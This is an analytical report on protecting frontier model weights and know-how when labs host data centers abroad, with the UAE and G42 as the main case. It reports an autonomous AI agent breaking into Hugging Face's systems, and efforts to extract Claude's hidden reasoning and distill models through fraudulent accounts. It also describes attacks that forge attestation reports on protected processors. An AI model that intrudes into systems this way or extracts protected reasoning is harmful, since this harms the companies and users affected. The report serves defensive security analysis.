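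In Abu Dhabi a formal order might be unnecessary, since the national security adviser controls G42. But the UAE has a strong reason not to seize anything openly, because doing so would endanger its supply of Nvidia chips and other US technology. According to The Straits Times, it agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centers in return for that supply. The agreement is a weaker deterrent to secret copying, which would endanger the supply only if someone found out. No host state is publicly known to have forced a partner to hand over a lab's weights, but few states have had the opportunity.

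### War damage in the Gulf

In early March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centers in the UAE, and a drone landed near a third, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power, according to Fortune (2026). Water from the firefighting also damaged equipment. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that Amazon warned from the start that recovery would be slow.

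Cloud companies usually spread a service over several nearby data centers so that it keeps running if one fails. This didn't protect customers in the Middle East because attacks damaged several sites at once, as Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. On March 24, Amazon confirmed another disruption in Bahrain after drone attacks, according to Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026). At the end of April, Amazon expected repairs to take several more months, and its services in the region were still not back to normal in September.

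Amazon told customers to move whatever they could still reach to other regions and restore the rest from remote backups, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). That advice deals with lost service, but an AI lab has its own copy of the weights at home, so it would worry more about the copy left at the damaged site.

A power cut quickly clears the weights from the chips' memory, but drives that survive the blast can keep their contents for years. The cameras and door locks may have no power, the lab's foreign staff may have left the country, and firefighters, soldiers and salvage crews may be in the building. No public report describes anyone taking drives from Amazon's damaged sites. If drives went missing, the lab's best protection would be encryption with keys stored elsewhere.

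Stargate UAE could face the same problem. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video that named it as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. Reuters' sources confirmed that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked.

Emirati officials have since considered putting some of the campus's data centers underground and building the most sensitive ones, such as those for military data, inside mountains. The redesign also includes jamming equipment and interceptors for drones and missiles, and it probably includes blast-resistant concrete and more backup power and cooling. These measures would make a lab less likely to have to abandon a site, but they would do little to stop theft by people who work there. Air defenses may also bring the host state's armed forces closer to the machines.

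### Has anyone stolen a leading model's weights?

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there had been no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. That still appears to be true a year later for the closed models of leading labs.

RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked. The weights of Meta's first Llama model appeared online in March 2023, after Meta had given them to approved researchers. In January 2024 the head of the French lab Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. Neither leak required a break-in at the lab, so whether they count as theft depends partly on the definition. They are more relevant to overseas hosting than a break-in would be, because the weights got out after the lab had trusted someone else with a copy.

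Two companies that host models for others reported intrusions in 2026. One was Hugging Face, where an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the company's systems in July and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no theft of weights, but the company was still checking whether the intrusion had affected partners' or customers' data.

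The breach at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs and customizes models for more than 10,000 customers, came closer to weight theft. In early October, intruders used internal Fireworks credentials to get into customer accounts. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reported that the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited number of accounts. Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026) reported that later that month, intruders reached the company's development machines through the outside cloud provider hosting them. Fireworks' customers were therefore exposed to the mistakes of a supplier they hadn't chosen, much as an AI lab that hosts its models abroad depends on its partner's contractors.

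The affected models were probably not a leading lab's secret models, since Fireworks AI's *Own your specialized intelligence* advertises a service for running and training open models. It is unclear from public accounts whether the intruders took a usable copy. The incident is still the closest thing to a confirmed weight theft from a hosting company.

Fireworks' first notice reported no sign of unauthorized access to customers' models or datasets, according to *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026). The company corrected this notice about a month later, after an outside investigation, so an early statement that the weights are safe may only mean that the investigation is unfinished.

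A lab may never discover that its weights were stolen, because copying them leaves the original in place. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A government could run a stolen model privately for years, and a lab that discovered the theft might prefer not to tell its customers and investors.

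The lack of reported thefts is better evidence about criminals, because people would probably have recognized a leading closed model if a gang had posted or sold it, as they did with Llama. Criminals can also make money more easily by hijacking a company's paid access to a model and reselling it. Google's investigators have seen this run up charges of more than $100,000 in a single day.

Overseas hosting partners have hardly any record to judge by, since even Stargate UAE was probably not yet serving customers in early December 2026. The absence of known thefts from such new sites is almost no evidence of how safe the weights will be there.

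## How could training methods and operating expertise reach the partner?

Training methods are most exposed when a lab trains models at the partner's site and the partner's staff can log in to the machines. They are much less exposed at an inference site. Operating expertise is harder to protect, because the partner learns much of it by doing the work the lab pays it to do. Rivals can also obtain both kinds of know-how without hosting anything. In 2026 American labs accused Chinese companies of copying their models' abilities through user accounts, and a judge sentenced a former Google engineer who had copied data center secrets while working there.

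### What a training run leaves on the machines

A training run requires the lab's code on the machines, along with configuration files that specify settings such as the model's size and the amount of data in each step. One of these files usually lists how much data to draw from each source. A rival who read that file could quickly learn a mixture that the lab may have spent months choosing through experiments.

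Training logs record the model's error at each step, any sudden jumps in it, and what the engineers changed before restarting. A rival could use them to learn which problems to expect. Checkpoints saved during training would let the rival test when each ability appeared.

However, a partner that copied an entire training run would know what the lab did but often not why. Labs choose their settings by running many smaller experiments, often elsewhere, and the reasons for a choice may exist only in a chat message or in someone's memory. Not knowing those reasons would matter as soon as the partner wanted to train a different model on different chips.

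| Material | Training site | Inference-only site |
|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | Yes, by the end of the run | Yes |
| Training code and settings | Yes | No |
| Training data and its mixture | Yes | No, though the model's vocabulary gives hints |
| Logs and checkpoints | Yes | No |
| Tasks and graders for reinforcement learning | If that stage runs there | No |
| Software for serving the model | Sometimes | Yes |
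| Users' questions and the model's full answers | Few or none | Yes |

The most useful methods at an inference site are in the serving software, which splits a large model across many chips and groups requests to keep the chips busy. That software lowers the cost of every answer. The weights reveal little about how the lab trained the model.

A technician who looks after the pumps normally sees none of these files, but the company that runs the building sees the electricity meter. Because the chips work in step during training, the site's power use rises and falls with them. Meta's 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models describes swings of tens of megawatts. The building's operator could tell from the meter when a run started, stopped or crashed, and could roughly estimate how much computing went into the model. Labs often keep that figure private, but it wouldn't help a rival much.

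### A version of ChatGPT for the UAE

Joint work on a model can reveal training methods even if the lab trains nothing at the partner's site. OpenAI and G42 have been partners since October 2023, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products*. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the two companies were working on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE government in February 2026. It would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who worked on it said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

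Albergotti explains that OpenAI is adapting an existing model for this rather than training a new one. It uses post-training, a later and much cheaper stage that changes how a model behaves. The companies have not said publicly what G42's staff see, but the usual steps give a fair idea. People write sample questions with the answers the client wants, train the model on them, test the result and mark the bad answers, then repeat the cycle.

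G42 and the government are the obvious choice to write the samples and test the model, since they know the dialect and the political limits. OpenAI can do the training in the United States. G42's staff would then see their own samples and the model's answers before and after training, much as any business does when it pays to customize a model. They would learn how many samples it takes to change the model's behavior and which changes don't last. This knowledge is useful, but it reveals little about how OpenAI made the original model.

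G42's engineers would learn more if they worked in the same room as OpenAI's, as CyberPoint's and DarkMatter's staff did in the UAE. They might then hear why a training attempt failed, or see OpenAI's internal tools and unreleased models. A person familiar with the work told Albergotti that subtle adjustments can help a model make better use of dialect samples already in its original training data. A G42 engineer who learned how to make those adjustments could try them on an open model right away.

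G42 already has models to which it could apply what it learns. In December 2025, G42 and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), in Abu Dhabi, released a Hindi-English model, NANDA 87B. They built it on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, according to MENA Startup Digest's *UAE’s G42 To Deploy 8 Exaflops Of AI Compute In India*. The extra 17 billion weights suggest that they enlarged Meta's model as well as retraining it. G42 therefore knew how to adapt a large model to another language before anyone reported the ChatGPT project, and it had learned at least part of this by working with weights that Meta gives away.

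### What people learn by running a cluster

The people who run a large AI cluster learn to deal with problems that a smaller data center rarely has:

- **Power:** When thousands of chips pause together, the site's demand drops within moments. Engineers learn how much battery capacity and what controls they need to protect the equipment and the local grid.
- **Cooling:** The newest racks produce too much heat for air alone, so technicians learn to run liquid through them, keep it clean and find leaks before they ruin a server.
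- **Network layout:** Chips that exchange the most data should be close together in the network. One dirty connector can slow a whole job without stopping it, which makes the fault hard to find.
- **Failures:** Staff learn which parts fail early, how many spares to keep and when to replace a chip that still works but makes errors.
- **Scheduling:** Operators decide which jobs get which machines and how many machines to leave idle as replacements.

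Meta's Llama 3 paper shows how much of this work there is. During 54 days of training on up to 16,384 chips, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. It traced roughly 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have an interruption every half hour.

Meta's engineers had to intervene significantly only three times, because software handled the other failures. Much of the skill of dealing with failures is therefore in the lab's own code, which finds the faulty machine and restarts the job without it. A technician told to replace server 412 can do so without learning how the software identified it as faulty.

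How much a partner learns depends on which parts of the operation it runs. At Stargate UAE, Khazna's staff will probably learn about power and cooling, while OpenAI and Oracle handle the network, failures and scheduling. Humain could learn about all five if it and xAI do operate data centers together.

Operating expertise also spreads through contractors and suppliers. The electricians and pipefitters who build one site will look for work at the next. Nvidia and the makers of cooling equipment see many customers' problems and use what they learn to improve the products and advice they sell to everyone. This makes operating expertise hard for any single lab to keep to itself, with or without a partner abroad, and lets a partner buy some of it.

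### Who taught G42?

G42's plans in India are the best public evidence of what it can do for itself. In February 2026 it announced a supercomputer for India with MBZUAI, the American chipmaker Cerebras and India's Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC). In May G42 announced that it and C-DAC would install, deploy, operate and maintain the machine, which is the full range of work a lab might worry about teaching a partner.

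The skills behind this project seem to come mainly from Cerebras. The machine will use Cerebras' CS-3 systems, according to GDN Online, a Bahraini news site. MENA TECH, a regional technology site, reported that a Cerebras executive pointed to the Condor Galaxy supercomputers that Cerebras and G42 had already set up in the United States. Cerebras announced the first of these, in California, in July 2023 and said it would operate that machine itself. G42 and C-DAC would operate the one in India, so G42 has moved from paying a supplier to do this work to promising to do it with C-DAC.

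The project is still only a promise, which makes it weaker evidence than a working machine, and the partners gave no timeline in February. It is also fairly small. Its planned 8 exaflops (8 billion billion calculations per second) would equal at most about 8,000 Nvidia H100s, or some 3% of the computing power expected from the first phase of Stargate UAE. A team that has run 64 Cerebras systems also still has a lot to learn about running 100,000 Nvidia chips, because the skills only partly carry over. Cerebras makes each processor from a whole silicon wafer, so its customers need far fewer processors and have less trouble spreading a model across them.

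G42 could also train models before it worked with OpenAI. In August 2023, two months before the OpenAI partnership began, its subsidiary Inception, together with MBZUAI and Cerebras, released Jais, an Arabic-English model with 13 billion weights. They had trained it from scratch on the first Condor Galaxy machine.

Microsoft then announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024, according to *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a review by the Washington think tank CSIS. As part of the deal, G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. G42 may have learned about security procedures and about selling cloud services to governments, although none of its later projects clearly shows this. Khazna's experience with ordinary data centers predates all of these partnerships.

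It is hard to find anything that G42 clearly learned from OpenAI. G42 announced the India project before any Stargate UAE building was finished, so the project can't draw on experience of running that site. Khazna's engineers have probably learned something from meeting OpenAI's and Oracle's requirements for the buildings, and they will learn more once the chips are running. A better test of what G42 has learned will come if it later builds and runs a large Nvidia cluster for someone else without American operators.

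G42 may also pass on what it learns. In India, engineers from C-DAC and G42 will work together. The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 and MBZUAI join US firm Cerebras* (2026) reported that in Vietnam, G42 signed a framework agreement with a consortium that has committed to building three data centers, with "consumption commitments" of up to $1 billion. It is unclear who will run the data centers. If G42 does, its staff could use what they learned in Abu Dhabi on a project in which OpenAI has no part.

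G42 doesn't seem to want to rely on closed American models alone. In July 2026 it joined an alliance for open AI that Nvidia started, and its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said that "frontier open models are essential" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*).

### Distillation through ordinary accounts

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which copies ability without copying weights. Labs routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival can distill a lab's model by opening accounts, sending millions of questions and training its own model on the answers.

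Just Security, a law and policy journal, noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reported distillation campaigns in February 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The company later accused Alibaba of doing far more. The first Alibaba figures come from a letter to American lawmakers that Lawfare, a legal affairs site, described. The second set is from September and was reported by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd on its website.

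| Company accused by Anthropic | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Part of the 24,000 |
| Moonshot | Reported February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | Over 13 million | Part of the 24,000 |
| Alibaba, first count | April 22 to June 5, 2026 | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 |
| Alibaba, second count | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 |

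The two Alibaba counts overlap in time, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. It is unclear why the second has five times as many exchanges from far fewer accounts.

The US government had already made similar accusations. On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published more details in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named six companies and called distillation the core of the companies' AI development. Later that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

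China rejected the accusations. A foreign ministry spokesperson credited the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance," and four of the companies did not immediately respond to questions, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026). That description of the technique is accurate, but the American complaint is about fake accounts and broken terms of use, which the ministry didn't address in its reply.

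The evidence that large campaigns took place is fairly good. Anthropic matched account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and watched MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Outsiders can't check those records, but several American companies have made similar accusations.

The claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development is weaker. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. Those two models came out in August and September 2025, respectively, months after DeepSeek released R1, so they can't have helped train the original version. The agencies may have meant later updates, but the mistake or omission makes it hard to judge how much DeepSeek gained.

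Distillation mostly gives a rival the results of training methods, not the methods, but it can supply part of a method. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which is one of the main jobs in reinforcement learning. The rival still needs its own chips, code and engineers.

It is also fast. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, to train its Kimi K3 model. By early September, Kimi K3 was winning users in the United States.

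A company that can open accounts this easily has little reason to host a data center just to copy a public model's answers. But hosting could give it two things that accounts don't. One is the model's full reasoning, which developers hide or shorten because it makes such good training material. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a lab that sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most of the requests failed. Someone with administrator rights on the machines might be able to copy the reasoning directly, and the developer would have no suspicious account to ban.

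A hosting partner could also get access to models that the public can't use. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it offers only to selected users. If a lab ran such a model at a partner's site, staff there could have more direct access to its answers than any outside distiller.

### Linwei Ding and Google's data center secrets

The best-documented theft of operating expertise was by an employee of a lab's own company. Between May 2022 and April 2023, the Google software engineer Linwei Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal Google Cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents covered Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The original indictment alleged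 that Ding pasted the text into a notes app on a work laptop and converted the notes to PDF files, which helped to avoid immediate detection.

Ding was meanwhile in talks to become chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company, and then founded another, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning.

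A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding meant to help the Chinese government or knew he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The State Department sanctioned Ding's business network in October, and Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

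Unlike an outside thief, Ding already had permission to read the documents, so keeping every data center in the United States would not have stopped him. A hosting partner's staff would probably have seen less, because they don't need a chip's design documents to run it.

No public evidence shows that Ding's companies built a supercomputer with the files, and the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Documents may be of limited use without the people who wrote them. But Ding also had little time to use the files, because American agents arrested him in March 2024, about three months after the download.

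### Hiring and published research

Hiring the lab's staff is usually legal and brings the unwritten know-how that Ding's files lacked. Some workers took this route from car ventures to Chinese carmakers. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta, a domestic rival, had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A wealthy host state could make similar offers to people anywhere, but hosting makes recruiting easier because the lab's engineers come to the country and the partner sees which of them solve the hard problems.

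A partner can also learn training methods and operating expertise from published research. Meta's account of its failures, repairs and settings for Llama 3 is free to read, as are DeepSeek's detailed papers on V3 and R1. Nvidia publishes designs for large clusters because they help it sell chips. The leading closed labs publish much less. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training compute, and a partner at a training site might be able to learn details like these.

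A partner that hosts an inference site learns little about training methods beyond what a determined rival can get by other routes, but one that hosts a training site could learn a lot more. Operating expertise is harder to get by other routes because papers and stolen documents can't replace practice on a large cluster. Few companies have such a cluster, and a hosting deal gives the partner regular access to one.

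### Which know-how lasts

Exact training settings become outdated fastest because they suit only one model on one type of chip. Serving software also needs frequent changes because Nvidia releases a new generation of chips about once a year.

General training methods stay useful longer but are hard to keep secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and kept the details private. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, a similar model, and published its own training method. The US agencies believe DeepSeek also distilled American models, which would have helped it, but other labs could then use the published method without that help.

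Training data, such as a well-filtered collection of text or a set of difficult tasks with reliable graders, can remain useful for later models for years. A lab that trains abroad may therefore have more reason to worry about its data than about its training settings.

Skill with power, cooling and construction probably stays useful longest. Chips change, but a crew that has brought one 200-megawatt building into service will make fewer mistakes on the next, whoever the tenant is. Some of that skill will need updating as racks become hotter and heavier. Partners can also lose it, because experienced crews are in demand and competitors can hire them away.

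## Can technical safeguards protect weights from the company that runs the building?

Current safeguards can stop most attempts to steal model weights from outside a data center. They offer much less protection against the company that runs the building, because the makers of the leading protected processors don't promise that their chips will withstand an attack by someone who opens the server. Researchers have proposed hardware that might withstand such an attack, but it is probably several years away.

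### How encrypted weights become a running model

A lab can encrypt the weights before sending them abroad and keep the key at home, which makes a stolen drive useless. But chips can't run a large model on encrypted weights at a practical speed, so the machine has to decrypt them first. Confidential computing makes this safer by using processor features that keep data encrypted in memory and shielded from the machine's owner while programs use it.

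*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how confidential computing works on a server with Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing for AI. The Intel processor sets up a confidential virtual machine, a sealed-off computer inside the server whose memory the server's own operating system can't read. The GPUs start in a matching confidential mode and encrypt the data they send to the processor and to each other.

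Before releasing the decryption key, the lab needs evidence that the machine is in this state, which it gets through attestation. As the machine starts, the processor records a fingerprint of the software it loads and signs the record with a key that only a genuine chip should hold. The GPU produces a similar report. The lab's key server, which can be on another continent, checks both reports and sends the decryption key only if they match the expected values.

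| Step | What should happen | What the host could try |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The lab sends encrypted weights and keeps the key | Copy the file and wait for a chance to get the key |
| Startup | The processor records which software it loads | Load altered software, which the record should reveal, or fit altered hardware, which it may not |
| Attestation | The machine proves its state with a signed report | Extract the signing key and forge a report |
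| Key release | The lab's server checks the report and sends the key | Seize the server, or put pressure on its staff, if they are in the country |
| Use | The machine decrypts the weights inside protected memory | Attach equipment to the memory, or exploit a flaw in the lab's software |

If the key server is outside the host state, local officials can't simply seize it, and the lab can cut off the site after a dispute by refusing the key to any machine that restarts. Machines that are still running keep their decrypted copy of the weights, so anyone who took over the site would want to keep the power on.

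Slower performance is no longer a strong reason to avoid confidential computing. *CloakLM* cites a slowdown of roughly 10% to 20% as one reason most inference still runs without it. Asad and Grunseid tested Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs by running each model on the same server with the protection on and off. They measured a slowdown of 1% to 3% for well-configured inference and 10% to 13% for training on eight GPUs. With standard software that lacked the right settings, the slowdown was 30% to 40%.

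Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells such services. They measured the protection's overhead but did not test its security, and they used a single server, whereas a lab may spread a large model over many. The protected mode also disables some of the tools engineers use to find out why a program is slow.

Sources disagree about whether Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs encrypt their own memory, which holds the weights while the model runs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says that Blackwell encrypts this memory and the H100 does not. *CloakLM* says that both generations control who may read the memory but leave its contents unencrypted. If *CloakLM* is right, someone who could probe the chip directly might read the weights. This would be harder than tapping the server's main memory, because the GPU's memory is in the same package as the GPU rather than on a removable module. Outsiders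 can't easily settle the question because Nvidia's system is, according to IBM Research's *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

### Attacks with cheap equipment

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small security company published TEE.fail, an attack on the newest protected processors from Intel and AMD. It uses an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot, to record the encrypted data passing through. The board costs less than $1,000 to build from off-the-shelf parts, according to SecurityWeek. Two similar attacks published shortly before, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only with an older type of memory.

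These attacks exploit the predictable way the processors encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. Someone who watches these results for long enough can learn what data each one stands for and eventually work out secret keys.

For an AI lab, the most serious finding is that the researchers extracted attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines. Anyone with such a key can sign false reports. Nvidia's GPU protection relies on the main processor, so the researchers could defeat that too and run AI workloads, in their words, "without any TEE protections" (The Hacker News, 2025). A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is the protected area that confidential computing creates. A host could therefore send the lab a forged report, receive the decryption key and read the weights on an unprotected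 server, without touching the machines that serve customers.

The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). A building technician shouldn't have that control, but a company that owns the chips could take a spare server, install its own operating system and work on it undisturbed. Inserting the board into a server already in use would normally require switching the server off, which could look like an ordinary repair.

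Some attacks don't require opening the server. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of confidential computing, cites a 2026 paper on a software-only attack against EPYC Milan, an AMD server processor from 2021. The attack extracts the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. A lab can respond by refusing to send keys to Milan processors, if the partner has newer ones.

### What the manufacturers promise

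Intel confirmed that TEE.fail affects its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6, the family that Asad and Grunseid used in their tests. But Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) still treats physical attacks of this type as out of scope. AMD also considers them out of scope and planned no fix, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer about another attack that requires access to the motherboard.

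AMD made at least one exception in December 2025, when it released fixes for an attack it considered outside its threat model, the list of attacks a product is supposed to resist. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* covers the fixes. The flaw requires physical access, and AMD could correct it by updating the chip's built-in software. TEE.fail is harder to fix because the processor itself would have to encrypt memory differently. An earlier Intel product for consumer machines resisted this type of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. Sakurai thinks waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic.

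Manufacturers do fix many flaws that a dishonest host could exploit through software. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* reports a fix for one that could have let the program managing a server's virtual machines interfere with a protected virtual machine. But manufacturers also exclude some software snooping from the attacks they protect against. After researchers traced which parts of memory a protected Intel machine was using, AMD's *TDXRay* stated that such techniques were already known and out of scope for AMD's own products. These memory patterns reveal more about what a program is doing than about the data itself, so they probably threaten users' privacy more than the weights.

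The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a company that rents machines from Microsoft or Google, because that customer worries about hackers and curious administrators but trusts the cloud provider to secure the building. An AI lab with a hosting partner has to consider that the partner itself might steal the weights. Advertising can obscure this difference, and Ars Technica's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses from Nvidia, AMD* criticized "exaggerated promises and misconceptions" among the companies that rely on these protections.

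### Proving who manages a machine

As a remedy, Sakurai proposes that each machine prove which organization manages it. Every protected processor has a unique identity number. The organization signs a certificate for that number, and the lab's key server checks the certificate along with the attestation report. In Sakurai's prototype, the extra check took about five milliseconds. AMD already offers cloud providers something similar, and Intel has a version for owners of Intel machines.

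Such a certificate would stop a thief from attacking a server in a garage and passing it off as one in a guarded data center. But Sakurai assumes that the attacker can't physically reach the organization's machines, and a hosting partner can. If G42 signed the certificates, they would prove only that G42 had the machines.

The idea would help more if the lab signed the certificates itself before the servers reached the site. The host couldn't then use a spare server to obtain the decryption key and would have to tamper with a certified one. The lab could also withdraw the certificate of any machine that went offline and restore it only after its own staff had inspected the machine. A site with thousands of servers and constant repairs would need many of these inspections.

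### What the SL5 standard would require abroad

RAND's 2024 report on the theft of weights also defined five security levels. The first should stop amateurs, the third criminal gangs, and the fifth, SL5, should plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what labs would have to start planning now to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It is a preliminary draft from a nonprofit task force that worked with security staff from AI labs, and it assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion.

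Under the draft, a lab keeps its most sensitive weights in "weight enclaves," isolated parts of a network that has no outside connection. Each enclave has to be in a single facility. Only software that the lab has tested and signed can run there, so an engineer can't log in and try out new code. Hardware limits how much data can leave, and larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives.

The machines are in windowless rooms with shielding against stray radio signals. At least two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times, and anyone without that clearance, including a supplier's technician, needs a constant escort.

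As written, the draft doesn't fit a site that serves the public, because it covers development, training and internal use and prohibits outside network connections. The announced purposes of Stargate UAE include quick answers for nearby users. A lab could still use signed software, a single facility and an outbound limit there, but this would fall short of SL5.

The escort rule would be expensive abroad. Large clusters break down so often that the lab would need cleared staff on site day and night, either to accompany the partner's technicians or to do the repairs themselves. If the lab's staff did the repairs, the partner would also gain less operating expertise.

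Vetting these people would be difficult too. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can vet staff well enough without a government's help, and they do not settle how to screen non-US citizens and staff in international offices. In Abu Dhabi, the government best placed to check a local technician's background is also one of the possible adversaries. Another open question is how to isolate the power, cooling and fire suppression systems that protected areas share. A partner such as Khazna may well run those systems.

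The draft bars enclaves at different facilities from connecting directly over a network. If the UAE spreads its campus over several locations, a lab following the draft couldn't train one model across them in the usual way. Someone would also have to carry each new model from the lab's enclave at home to the one abroad. The draft concentrates on features that take years to plan, such as how the rooms are built. The first two buildings in Abu Dhabi are already complete, so any of these features they lack will be slow to add.

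### How low would the bandwidth limit have to be?

An outbound bandwidth limit is a cap on how much data can leave a protected part of a data center in a given time. Its main advantage is that it can work even if the lab never notices the thief. The cap depends on the size of the model and how long the lab wants a theft to take:

cap = size of the weights ÷ shortest acceptable time for a theft

To make stealing a one-terabyte model take at least two years, the cap would have to be about 127 kilobits per second. If the thief could compress the weights sevenfold, as Brown and colleagues did with a small model, the cap would have to be about 18 kilobits per second.

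A research site might manage with so little bandwidth, but a popular public service could not. Text answers for 100 million users take about 280 megabits per second, and at that rate a terabyte could leave in eight hours. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a cap works only if the weights are much larger than the data that legitimately has to leave. They suggest, among other measures, removing the model's reasoning from its answers before they cross the boundary.

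Dividing the site into small groups of chips would allow a lower cap for each group. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside the group and slow ones to the outside, to prevent banned training runs. The same design could also slow theft. If 1,000 groups shared the 100 million users equally, each would need only about 280 kilobits per second. Stealing a terabyte through one group would then take 11 months, or about seven weeks with sevenfold compression.

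This is a rough illustration, because the caps would have to allow for peaks in real traffic. A thief who had broken into every group could also take a different piece of the model from each and finish within hours. That would leave no capacity for customers' answers, so the lab should notice quickly.

Labs have started to use bandwidth limits. In May 2025, Anthropic said it had introduced preliminary ones as part of a set of protections not designed to stop the most capable states. But these limits do little against a partner whose staff can reach the drives and the network equipment.

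### Hardware that never releases the weights

*AI Security Priorities* proposes a secure weight module, a sealed device that would store the weights and do all the computing on them. It would accept questions and return answers but have no command for reading out the weights and no operating system for an intruder to take over. The weights would sit in write-once memory, separate from the memory for questions and answers. The device would erase its secrets if someone tried to open the case.

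Banks already use small devices of this type to protect cryptographic keys, but those do fairly simple calculations. A secure weight module would need roughly the computing power of a full GPU. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance against state attackers will take 18 months to four years to develop, and the complete module is probably several years from production. The aim is to keep the slowdown below 10%.

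A host would run these modules much as China ran Russia's sealed centrifuges. Its technicians could replace a whole module but not repair one, and the lab would need a safe way to collect or destroy broken modules. The modules also couldn't prevent distillation.

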